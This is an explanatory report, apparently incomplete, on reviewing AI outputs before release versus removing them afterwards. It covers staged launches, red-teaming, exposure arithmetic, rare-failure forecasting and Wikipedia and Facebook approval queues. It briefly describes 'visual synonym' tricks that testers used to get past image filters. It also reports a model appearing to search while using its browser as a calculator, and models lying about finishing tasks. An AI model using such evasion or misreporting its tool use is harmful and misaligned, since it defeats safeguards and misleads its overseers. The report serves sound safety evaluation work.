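# Human review of public-facing AI outputs before release, and its effect on harm

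## Review before release and removal after it: the basic terms

Many companies now offer the public generative AI systems that write text, answer questions and make pictures on request. Some outputs are harmful. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, and an image generator can make a sexual picture of a real person without their consent. The organisations behind these systems use both people and software to limit the harm, and they have to decide whether people step in before the public sees anything, while the first users are trying the product, or after a harmful output is already circulating.

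For AI products, *review before release* is any check by people before an output, or the product that makes it, reaches the public. A filter that blocks outputs with nobody looking at them does not count, although people often test and tune such filters. *Removal after release* means taking down or correcting an output once it is public, usually because a user reported it or software flagged it. Online publishers faced this choice long before generative AI. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015) distinguished moderators who act *ex ante*, to prevent bad behaviour, from those who act *ex post*, to clean up after it.

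### Where people can step in

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has offered image generators to the public since 2022, and its documents describe most of the ways people can check them.

In *sample testing*, people judge a sample of outputs before launch, and the company uses the result to decide whether to release the product or change it. For example, testers enter a few thousand requests into an image generator, reviewers look at the pictures, and the share that breaks the rules gives an estimate of how often the public would see such pictures. A sample can also help to tune a filter. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document for one of the company's earlier image generators, staff checked 1,024 images by hand to decide how to sort the training pictures for a filter against sexual content. Software now does some of this judging. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 2.5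 in September 2026 after an automated evaluation, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warns that the automated labels may contain errors.

In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful outputs so that the developer can fix the faults. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to US military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. A tester whose request for an image of blood fails may ask for "red liquid" instead, a trick that OpenAI calls a visual synonym. Testers of the company's DALL·E image generators used visual synonyms to get past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Such a finding proves that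 a fault exists, but estimating how often ordinary users will run into it requires a fair sample of ordinary requests.

Under *item-by-item approval*, a person must approve each output before anyone else sees it. Facebook lets the volunteer leaders of its groups review posts this way. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes a queue that holds members' posts, sometimes for hours or days, until a leader accepts them. An advertiser that makes twenty pictures a day with an image generator could review them all with one editor. OpenAI could not review its images this way, because people make more than 3 billion a week with its models, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each image and worked a forty-hour week would clear 14,400, so the company would need over 200,000 reviewers. Instead, software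 checks the request and then the finished picture, and blocks a picture that breaks the rules before the user sees it.

A *staged release* opens the product to a small group and widens access as evidence of safety comes in. *Live supervision* means that staff read outputs as early users receive them, or soon after, and can step in. The two often go together, but a company can limit access without reading any outputs.

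OpenAI released DALL·E 2, its image generator, in stages in 2022, with some supervision. At first only about 400 people could use it, including employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* on 18 May that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, and a wider trial followed in July. Meanwhile, OpenAI's system flagged suspect images that users had downloaded or shared, and human reviewers judged them. Users with a confirmed violation lost their accounts.

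Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. If software had automatically removed every flagged image, most removals would have been *false alarms*, meaning harmless outputs that a check holds, changes or removes. The published figures leave out any harmful images that nobody flagged, so they cannot be used to calculate a *detection rate*, the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer or system catches.

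Users already had the picture by the time a reviewer looked at it. The supervision therefore worked much like removal after release for those first users, while it was part of a review before release for the people still on the waiting list. Staff can sometimes act faster when a system has few users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. One interviewee had worked on a therapy system whose staff contacted test users who showed signs of distress and brought in a human counsellor for the serious cases.

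Once a generator is open to everybody, the remaining option is removal, which means taking down a picture that a user has shared or closing the account behind it. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses automated detection and human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. A suspension stops the user from making more harmful pictures but doesn't remove existing copies of earlier ones.

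### Who does the checking, and what they can stop

Holding back a single output, changing the product and stopping a launch each require separate authority, and the people who find the harm often lack all three.

Employees are closest to the release decision. They usually know how the system works and have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse the work, and that non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. Companies also hire contractors, often overseas, to do the work. OpenAI (2025) used its own network of outside testers and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, to test the image generator it added to ChatGPT that year. Contractors report their findings to the client, which decides what to do about them.

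Outside experts also give advice without having the final say. Ahmad and colleagues explain that each tester at OpenAI records the request, the output and usually a rating of the risk. Company staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they either write a new one or change how the model should behave. If testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company's view prevails. Testers' advice can still influence a release. Before DALL·E 2 came out, 23 outside researchers red-teamed it, and one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI was free to refuse but agreed.

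Volunteers' power to block what they review ranges from none to complete. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and none could have stopped a reply from reaching the public. But a volunteer who runs a gardening group on Facebook can turn on post approvals and reject any post. That volunteer has more power over a post than a biologist invited to review an AI system has over its launch.

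Managers decide when to launch a product, and they work to deadlines. Eleven of the people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a serious fault means expensive rework. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that they should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. In another case, testers broke into the back end of a weather-prediction system, and its leaders angrily ordered them to stop. Outside requirements provided some leverage. For example, a virtual try-on app at first fell short of the standards that Apple requires companies to meet to be in its App Store. Seventeen interviews, more than half of them with people who had under a year in the work, cannot show how common such pressure is, but they make it unsafe to assume that a tester who finds a fault can delay a release.

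### Published outputs and private replies

A *published output* is one that many people can see. For example, one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked at a social media platform where an AI system writes comments under users' posts. If staff delete a bad comment after an hour, they spare everyone who would have read it later.

A *private reply* goes to one person in a chat, who receives it at once, and nobody can recall it. The company can send a correction or delete the conversation, which may help if the reader has not yet acted on the reply, but there is no later audience to protect. Other readers can report a public post, but only the person who made the request can report a private reply, and that person may have wanted the harmful output.

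A picture from an image generator starts as a private reply and becomes a published output if the user posts it. Removal can then slow its spread, but only if staff at the services hosting the copies are willing and able to take them down.

### What counts as harm

The simplest measure of harm is the number of harmful outputs a system produces, meaning outputs that break a stated rule. *Exposure* is the number of times people see or receive a harmful output. *Severity* is how bad the output is, which red-teamers often record as low, medium or high. *Injury* is harm to a person, as when someone follows bad medical advice or loses a job over a fake picture. Injury is what people care about most and is the hardest to count, and exposure can be a poor stand-in for it. A fake sexual image seen by ten people may do great harm if those ten are the victim's classmates.

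For public content, measuring exposure is still much better than counting items. YouTube estimates what share of all views go to videos that break its rules by having reviewers judge a sample. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that the company prefers this measure to removal speed because a video that stays up for more than a day may get 100 views, while another gets thousands in the few hours before its removal. The rate also depends on the rules. It rose slightly when YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in 2025, because more videos then counted as violations, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

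Companies more often publish the number of items they removed. One edition of Google's *Transparency Report* gives a total of about 1.25 billion removed YouTube comments, about 82% of them spam, scams or misleading content. That total is nearly useless as a measure of harm prevented. It rises when there is more spam, and it counts every comment equally, whether it was a death threat or a dubious advert, and even if a million people read it before it was removed.

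It also leaves out harm that was prevented before release. Suppose one image generator launches untested and makes 10,000 harmful pictures, each of which gets 500 views before staff delete it. A rival's testers find the same fault before launch, and only 100 such pictures get through, each also with 500 views before deletion. The first company can report 100 times as many removals, but its harmful pictures got 5 million views, compared with 50,000 for its rival's.

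The effect of removing an item depends on how many more views it would have received. The *prevented share* is the share of an item's expected views or engagement that its removal prevented. If a picture would have drawn 2,000 views and staff delete it after 500, the prevented share is 75%. The 2,000 is an estimate, since nobody can observe the views that a deleted picture would have had.

### The missing comparison, and why user posts stand in for it

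The same difficulty affects every claim about review before release. To know how much harm it prevented, we need to know how much would have occurred under removal after release, with the same product and the same users. By Jang's figures, reviewers confirmed violations in fewer than 15 of every 100,000 images that early DALL·E 2 users downloaded or shared. The careful release may not explain that low rate, because OpenAI had picked those users and had asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces. An open launch might have led to far more harm, or removal afterwards might have worked perfectly well, and we cannot tell which from the record of the preview.

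A clean test would randomly assign similar groups of users to a product with review before release or to one with removal afterwards, and compare the harm. No known study has done this with a public AI product. A product without review before release would still have some safeguards. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, note that most systems that check material before publication also remove some of it later, so the useful measure is how much the earlier check reduces harm beyond what later removal achieves.

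Researchers have come closer to an answer by studying posts that people write. Tran and colleagues studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that adopted a system for vetting less trusted users' edits before ordinary readers see them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared Facebook groups that turned on post approvals with groups that did not. In each case, communities changed the timing of the check while much else stayed the same, and the sites kept detailed records. As with an AI product, somebody must decide whether an item breaks a rule, either before or after an audience sees it.

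Many AI outputs differ from group posts in volume and in how quickly people expect them. A few volunteers can review a group's queue, but nobody can review billions of images. A member may accept a day's wait for a post, but a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds. The results therefore apply best to AI outputs that an organisation publishes in modest numbers, and worst to live chat.

Moderation also affects human contributors and AI models differently. Grimmelmann argued that contributors who get feedback from moderators "learn to check themselves". Blocking a picture doesn't change what an image model produces unless its developer retrains it or changes the software around it, so the next user with the same request may get much the same result. The user can learn, though, especially after losing an account. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Tran and colleagues found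 little sign that vetting improved the quality of what Wikipedia's contributors submitted. Vetting helped mainly by keeping bad edits out of sight.

When an early trial of DALL·E 3 produced pictures of public figures, including some that users had not requested by name, OpenAI extended its list of blocked names and added a filter. Those changes applied to every later user, whereas refusing one person's post has no comparable effect on what other people write. Studies of user posts can therefore help estimate the value of a review queue, but they offer almost no evidence about the value of finding and fixing a fault in a model before launch.

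## How much harm each approach can prevent in principle

Nobody has run the full comparison on a real AI product, but simple arithmetic shows what each approach would have to achieve. Suppose an organisation publishes *N* outputs, a share *p* of them are harmful, and each harmful output gets *v* views on average over its lifetime. With no checks, the public's exposure is *N* × *p* × *v* harmful views. If a company publishes a million AI pictures, 0.1% of them are harmful, and each harmful picture gets 100 views on average, then the 1,000 harmful pictures get 100,000 views in total.

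Item-by-item approval prevents a share *c* × *s* of that exposure, where *c* is coverage, the share of harmful outputs that reach a reviewer before publication, and *s* is the detection rate. If reviewers look at every picture (*c* = 1) and catch 60% of the harmful ones (*s* = 0.6), 400 harmful pictures get through and receive 40,000 views.

Removal after release prevents a share *d* × (1 − *F*(*T*)) of the exposure to harmful outputs, where *d* is the share of harmful outputs that staff ever remove and *F*(*T*) is the share of an output's lifetime views that occur before its removal at time *T*. If staff remove 80% of the harmful pictures, but each only after it has had 75% of its views, they prevent 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, of the exposure. That leaves 80,000 harmful views, twice as many as approval before release leaves.

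An organisation can also use both approval and removal. If removal works equally well on the 400 pictures that reviewers missed, it cuts their 40,000 views to 32,000. Using both then prevents 48,000 more views than removal alone. In practice, removal may work less well on the missed pictures, because a harmful picture that looks innocent to one reviewer may look innocent to the next.

A private chat reply gets its only view at once, so *F*(*T*) is 1 and removal prevents no exposure.

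### When removal prevents more

Removal prevents more exposure than approval when *d* × (1 − *F*(*T*)) is greater than *c* × *s*. To turn this into a deadline, we need to know how quickly views arrive. If half of the remaining views arrive in every period of length *h*, the half-life, then 1 − *F*(*T*) = 2^(−*T*/*h*). The two approaches break even when

*T* = *h* × log₂(*d* / (*c* × *s*)).

With the numbers above, removal matches approval only if it happens within about 0.4 half-lives. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and found a median half-life of about 80 minutes. If the AI pictures spread at that speed, staff would have to remove them within 33 minutes. In the original example, 75% of views come before removal, which corresponds to a delay of 2 hours and 40 minutes.

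Other platforms are slower. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites a half-life of 8.8 days for YouTube, which would give staff more than three and a half days. Each row of the table after the first changes one or two parts of the original example.

| Situation | Views approval prevents | Views removal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60,000 | 20,000 |
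| Staff remove pictures after 30 minutes | 60,000 | 61,700 |
| Half-life is 8.8 days and removal takes two days | 60,000 | 68,300 |
| Only 30% of harmful pictures reach a reviewer | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Staff remove pictures instantly but find only half | 60,000 | 50,000 |

In the last row, staff never find half of the harmful pictures, so they can't prevent more than half of the exposure, however quickly they remove the rest.

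### Late views, copies and uneven delays

The half-life formula assumes that a post's rate of views keeps halving at regular intervals, but many posts have a longer tail. Schneider and Rizoiu cite a half-life of 105 minutes for Facebook posts, which under the formula means that 90% of the activity would come within six hours. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found that posts took 30 hours to get 90% of their engagement. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that removing a post on the second day can still prevent a little harm where the formula predicts almost none.

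Harmful posts also lead to other harmful posts. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this with tweets that used the hashtag #climatescam, where a typical post led directly to 0.75 others. Each of those led to 0.75 more, and so on, so one post grew into four in total. If staff removed every harmful post 24 hours after it appeared, the total would fall to about 2.8, a reduction of 29%. Under #americafirst, where a typical post led directly to only 0.44 others, the same policy would reduce the total by 13%. A reviewer who blocked the first post before publication would prevent the whole chain. The model assumes, without testing it, that harmful posts spread like the others under the same hashtag.

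A platform can try to remove everything about a false story instead of single posts. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated this approach in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. Acting within 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by about 94%, and acting after four hours cut it by about 56%. These estimates are generous because they assume the platform notices every such story and checks it in time.

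Removal times vary, so the average delay alone doesn't determine how many views removal prevents. Suppose the average delay is two half-lives, but staff have the same chance of finding a picture at every moment. Some pictures then disappear within minutes and others stay up for days. Removal prevents an average of 42% of views, compared with 25% if every removal took exactly two half-lives, because the quickest removals prevent so many views.

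In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated random delays of this kind in a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal that took a day on average cut views of illegal posts by only about 60%, and all five platforms whose records they examined were slower. The simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If they are more appealing, slow removal does less good than the model predicts.

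The average number of views can mislead too, because a few posts can get far more views than the rest. The tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues followed had an average of 46 views after about half an hour, but the median was 7, and about 0.5% had more than 1,000. If ten of the 1,000 harmful pictures drew half of all the views, staff who removed those ten immediately would halve the exposure. User reports may help staff find these pictures, since a picture that more people see has more chances to be reported.

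### False alarms and staff time

Reviewers also stop harmless outputs. Of the million pictures in the example, 999,000 are harmless. If reviewers wrongly hold 2% of these, they hold 19,980 harmless pictures along with the 600 harmful ones. Only about 3% of the held pictures are then harmful, because harmful pictures are rare to begin with. If 10% of the million pictures were harmful, the same reviewers would hold 60,000 harmful pictures and 18,000 harmless ones.

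A million pictures take about 2,800 hours to review at ten seconds each, or 69 forty-hour weeks. That is more than four and a half hours for each harmful picture stopped. Ten seconds is also fast for a review. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that moderators at large platforms handle 600 to 800 cases a day, or one every 36 to 48 seconds over an eight-hour day.

Removal takes much less time, because staff look only at what users or software have flagged. If one flag in ten is right, staff check 8,000 flags to find 800 harmful pictures, which takes 22 hours at ten seconds each. They prevent a third as many views as the approval team does, for less than 1% of the work. They also remove fewer harmless pictures, about 140 if they have the same 2% error rate. Pressure to act quickly can raise that rate, and Truong and colleagues warn that tight legal deadlines backed by fines may push platforms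 to remove lawful posts.

Software can reduce the time approval takes by choosing which pictures reviewers see. If a filter sends them 5% of all pictures, including 90% of the harmful ones, the review takes 139 hours, prevents 54% of the exposure and holds about 1,000 harmless pictures. Reviewing a random 5% would take just as long but prevent only 3% of the exposure. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how well the filter picks out harmful pictures.

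### Why a clean sample can miss rare harm

Sample testing takes even less reviewer time, since one person can judge 1,000 pictures in under three hours. But if 0.1% of a generator's pictures are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The company could find no harmful pictures in its test, launch the generator, and then publish about 1,000 harmful pictures in the first million.

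When a sample contains no harmful outputs, statisticians can still put an upper limit on the true harmful share. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small medical trials with no bad reactions. For samples of more than about 30, this is close to 3/*n*. If a thousand pictures are all harmless, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 harmful pictures in a million. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

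The rule also assumes that reviewers would notice any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch only 60% of harmful pictures, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.6 × *n*), so the rate could be as high as 0.5% even if they found no harm in 1,000 pictures. The sample must also resemble real use. Reviewers who check a thousand pictures of landscapes learn little about what happens when users ask for pictures of celebrities.

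Larger samples help, but they may still be too small for the biggest products. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI's language models on roughly 100,000 conversations each. At that size, a fault must occur in about 0.003% of answers to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At that rate, a service that makes 3 billion images a week, as OpenAI's does, would produce 90,000 harmful images a week.

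Finding a fault prevents harm only if somebody fixes it or delays the launch. Suppose a single fault causes half of the harmful pictures in the example. Reviewers who check 5,000 pictures, and still catch 60% of the harmful ones, have a 78% chance of spotting at least one picture caused by the fault. If the company then fixes the fault completely, it prevents 50,000 of the 100,000 views. Allowing for the chance of missing the fault, the test prevents about 39,000 views on average and takes 14 hours of reviewing, plus the repair work. Repairs are often only partial, since a filter that blocks one wording of a request may let another through.

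### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A company can learn more from a small test if it sends each request to the model many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times may comply on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to predict failures that a test had not yet produced. They measured each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Two requests may both be refused on the first try, even if one would succeed once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion.

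Jones and colleagues base the forecast on the ten most dangerous requests in the test, those with the highest elicitation probability *P*. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *P*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives reason to expect these points to fall close to a straight line. If the test has 1,000 requests, the researchers extend the line to estimate the score of the worst request in 100,000, then convert that score back into a probability.

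They tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from Anthropic. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. With that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, which is enough for a company to anticipate trouble but not to plan how many reviewers it needs. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

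Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that quickly. A user could get the same information worded in many other ways. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and the requests in both came from the same source. If attackers invent a new trick after launch, the forecast could be far too low.

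Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with less computation than asking every question thousands of times. They first showed that one answer per question is not enough, by putting 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

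Angell and colleagues reduced the number of attempts needed by altering each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. Suppose the altered model gives 200 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original is 4,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is then 0.4 divided by 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts.

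Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of answering one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully. For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings, none of them meant as an attack, the chance was nearly one in five. Angell and colleagues could still use 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. Their task was easier than that of Jones and colleagues, because the random split put versions of the same request in both groups.

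Importance sampling can fail if the altered model misses some of the ways the original goes wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how a few answers can then dominate the estimate and make it unstable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model. They start many answers and keep shifting computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to turn harmful. A more dangerous failure can occur with harms as rare as one in a billion, where a method that searches for triggering inputs often finds none and gives an estimate of zero (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

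OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's rule violations with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and software counted the replies that broke a rule. After launch, the same software counted violations in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use.

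OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast of how often a behavior would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while appearing to search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors arose because the test system worked slightly differently from the real one, which engineers may be able to correct.

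Overall, the replay did about as well as assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. It was more useful when behaviour changed, giving the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of bad behaviour whose rates changed by at least half. Large changes like these are the ones a company most needs to be warned about before launch.

Outsiders can't read private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With these chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll found far larger errors for faults linked to tool use, such as lying about having finished a task. The old chats rarely involve tool use.

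Even with OpenAI's own data, the replay can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit could appear almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, so OpenAI still relies on red-teaming to look for it.

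## Natural experiments: holding contributions for approval on Wikipedia and Facebook

Volunteers on Wikipedia and in Facebook groups have for years approved contributions one by one before publication. Many communities turned on approval on a known date, so researchers can compare the weeks or months before and after. But the communities chose to use approval, often because of problems that would have changed the amount of harm anyway.

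### How Wikipedia's queue works

Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and each sets many of its own rules. Anyone can change most articles, with or without an account, and the change normally appears at once. In 2008 the German edition became the first to use Flagged Revisions (FlaggedRevs), software that holds edits from people the community does not yet trust, including everyone without an account and most newcomers. The German edition automatically trusts editors after at least 300 edits and 30 comments.

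When an untrusted editor changes an article, the change joins a queue and readers keep seeing the last approved version. A volunteer reviewer can approve the change, correct it before publishing, or undo it. Edits by trusted editors normally skip the queue, but if the article already has a change waiting, they have to wait too, so one unreviewed change can hold back several good ones.

Tran and colleagues studied 17 of the 24 editions that had installed the software. They counted several kinds of edit in each of the 12 months before and after adoption. Because the German edition is vastly larger than, say, the Esperanto one, they expressed each count in standard deviations, a measure of how much that edition's own monthly figures varied. They then fitted this equation:

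*Y* = β₀ + β_w × *time* + β₁ × *on* + β₂ × *on* × *time* + ε

Here *Y* is the monthly count, *time* is the number of months since adoption, and *on* is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards. The term β_w gives each edition its own trend, β₁ measures the sudden change at adoption, β₂ any change in the trend afterwards, and ε is the error. This is an interrupted time series design. It has no comparison group of editions that never adopted the software, but the editions adopted it at different times, so a single outside event cannot easily explain a change they shared.

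The table gives the sudden change, β₁, in standard deviations. A rejected edit is one that somebody undid.

| Monthly measure | People without accounts | First-time editors with accounts | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

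### What the fall in visible bad edits means

The drops in the first row are very large, partly because of how Tran and colleagues counted. Before adoption, every edit that somebody later undid counted as visible, even if it had appeared for only ten seconds. After adoption, a bad edit by an untrusted person counted as visible only if a reviewer approved it and somebody later undid it. The count would therefore drop sharply as soon as the software started holding edits, even if the same vandals and volunteers kept working at the same speed.

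If the reviewers had approved everything without looking, the number of visible bad edits would hardly have changed, so they must have stopped most of the edits that other volunteers would have rejected.

The change of −1.78 standard deviations doesn't measure how much exposure to bad edits was prevented. Tran and colleagues counted edits rather than views, so an edit that lasted ten seconds counted as much as one that misled readers for a year. Standard deviations also don't show the percentage change. If a count drops from one steady level to another halfway through the period, the drop equals about two standard deviations whether it is 50% or 99%. A change of −1.78 therefore indicates a clean break, but bad edits could have fallen by almost any percentage.

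The reviewers were also looking mainly for obvious harm. German guidelines told them to stop "obvious willful defacement", which editors there complained was too vague. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024), based on seven interviews and 67 documents, shows that volunteers disagree about whether a reviewer should also check facts. One English editor imagined a vandal who writes that somebody's daughter is a porn star and cites a printed book, which raises the question of whether the reviewer must find the book. A plausible falsehood that nobody undid would not be counted as a rejected edit, before or after adoption. The Wikipedia result is therefore better evidence about whether review catches AI-generated insults than about whether it catches invented medical facts.

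### Contributors kept making the same mistakes

The share of edits that others rejected did not change significantly for any group, although supporters of approval had hoped that it would also improve what people submitted. People without accounts submitted fewer bad edits, but the p-value of 0.008 did not meet the threshold of 0.00625 (0.05 ÷ 8). Tran and colleagues set this stricter threshold because they were running many tests, and some results will look significant by chance.

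FlaggedRevs was a poor test of whether people learn from reviewers, because the software doesn't notify editors when a reviewer approves or rejects their work. Someone who makes a bad edit and never returns to the page may not find out what happened to it.

There is better evidence that the queue deterred some people from editing. After adoption, edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues write that this fall is not significant after their correction for multiple tests, but their table gives a p-value of 0.003, which is below the threshold. The mistake is probably in the text, because the estimate is three times its standard error, which is consistent with that p-value. The share of these edits that others rejected barely changed, which suggests that the queue deterred good edits as well as bad ones.

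First-time editors with accounts showed no such fall. But the method could reliably detect only sudden changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect.

A separate analysis followed nearly two million new editors who started in the 90 days before or after the adoption of FlaggedRevs. Before adoption, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits were undone came back to edit again. FlaggedRevs reduced that figure by 2%. In 2017, Hungarian Wikipedia administrators temporarily turned the software off to see whether more people would stay, and noticed no difference.

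### Two hours in German, two weeks in Russian

The wait for approval varies widely between Wikipedia's language editions. When Tran and colleagues checked, the German edition had 19,994 people with the right to review, and an edit by somebody without an account waited a median of two hours. The Russian edition had about an eighth as many reviewers (2,422), but its median wait was over 150 times as long, at more than 13 days. Waits stay short if reviewers keep up with new edits, but if they clear even slightly fewer than arrive, the backlog grows until people submit less or somebody recruits more reviewers.

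Tran, Take and colleagues later collected the waiting times of pages with unreviewed edits. These are the figures for six of the 11 editions they examined:

| Edition | Median wait | Average wait | Slowest 5% had waited at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| Polish | 2 hours | 10 hours | 43 hours |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 26 hours | 5 days |
| Albanian | 2 days | 34 days | 173 days |
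| Russian | 14 days | 20 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 62 days | 170 days |

These figures probably overstate the wait for a typical edit, because an edit that a reviewer approves within five minutes is unlikely to be in the queue at the time of the count. Even so, some Ukrainian and Albanian edits had been waiting for more than five months.

Long waits for review can also cause harm. If the approved version of an article contains a dangerous mistake and a reader without an account corrects it, everyone else keeps seeing the mistake until a reviewer approves the correction. Articles about current events also go out of date while updates wait for review. Some small Wikipedia editions asked developers to let them show readers the newest version, with a notice that nobody had reviewed it. This ended the wait but removed almost all of the protection.

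The English edition chose to review much less. In 2009 its editors concluded that they could not check changes to hundreds of thousands of articles. After years of trials and votes, they settled on a limited form of review called Pending Changes, which administrators turn on for articles that few people edit but vandals often attack. This concentrates reviewers' time where bad edits are most common. But an article usually gets this protection only after vandals have damaged it several times, and some editors complained that this defeated the purpose.

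### Why new installations stopped

By 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, was already refusing to install FlaggedRevs on more wikis. Its staff wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track software requests, that they believed the system put off new users, made an already difficult interface more confusing, and harmed both the quantity and quality of articles. A formal moratorium followed in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain the system. There have been no new installations since, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *FlaggedRev installation (deployment) requests (tracking)*.

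The foundation seems to have had little data on whether FlaggedRevs harmed participation. A member of its moderation tools team told Tran, Take and colleagues that he had asked coworkers for the numbers behind the decision and found only a "feeling that it was probably bad". Research since then suggests that any harm to newcomers was small, although FlaggedRevs may have harmed participation by people without accounts.

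The technical complaints had more substance. After the contractors who built the system moved on, volunteers maintained it, and eventually only one was left. The system's documentation, quoted on Wikimedia Phabricator, describes it as "clunky, complex and not recommended for production use". One feature strained the databases so much that it contributed to a general outage in March 2024, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Future of flaggedtemplates feature*.

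The halt is therefore weak evidence against approval as a way of preventing harm. After a year's trial, German editors voted 905 to 362 to keep the system, and they had enough reviewers to make it work. Many objectors disliked the principle of dividing editors into two classes on a site that had always invited everyone to take part.

### What happened in Facebook groups

Facebook's post approvals apply to every ordinary member, whereas FlaggedRevs holds only the edits of untrusted users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 8,767 Facebook groups that turned approvals on in spring and early summer 2021 and changed no other moderation setting. They compared these with a pool of 224,635 groups that changed no moderation settings.

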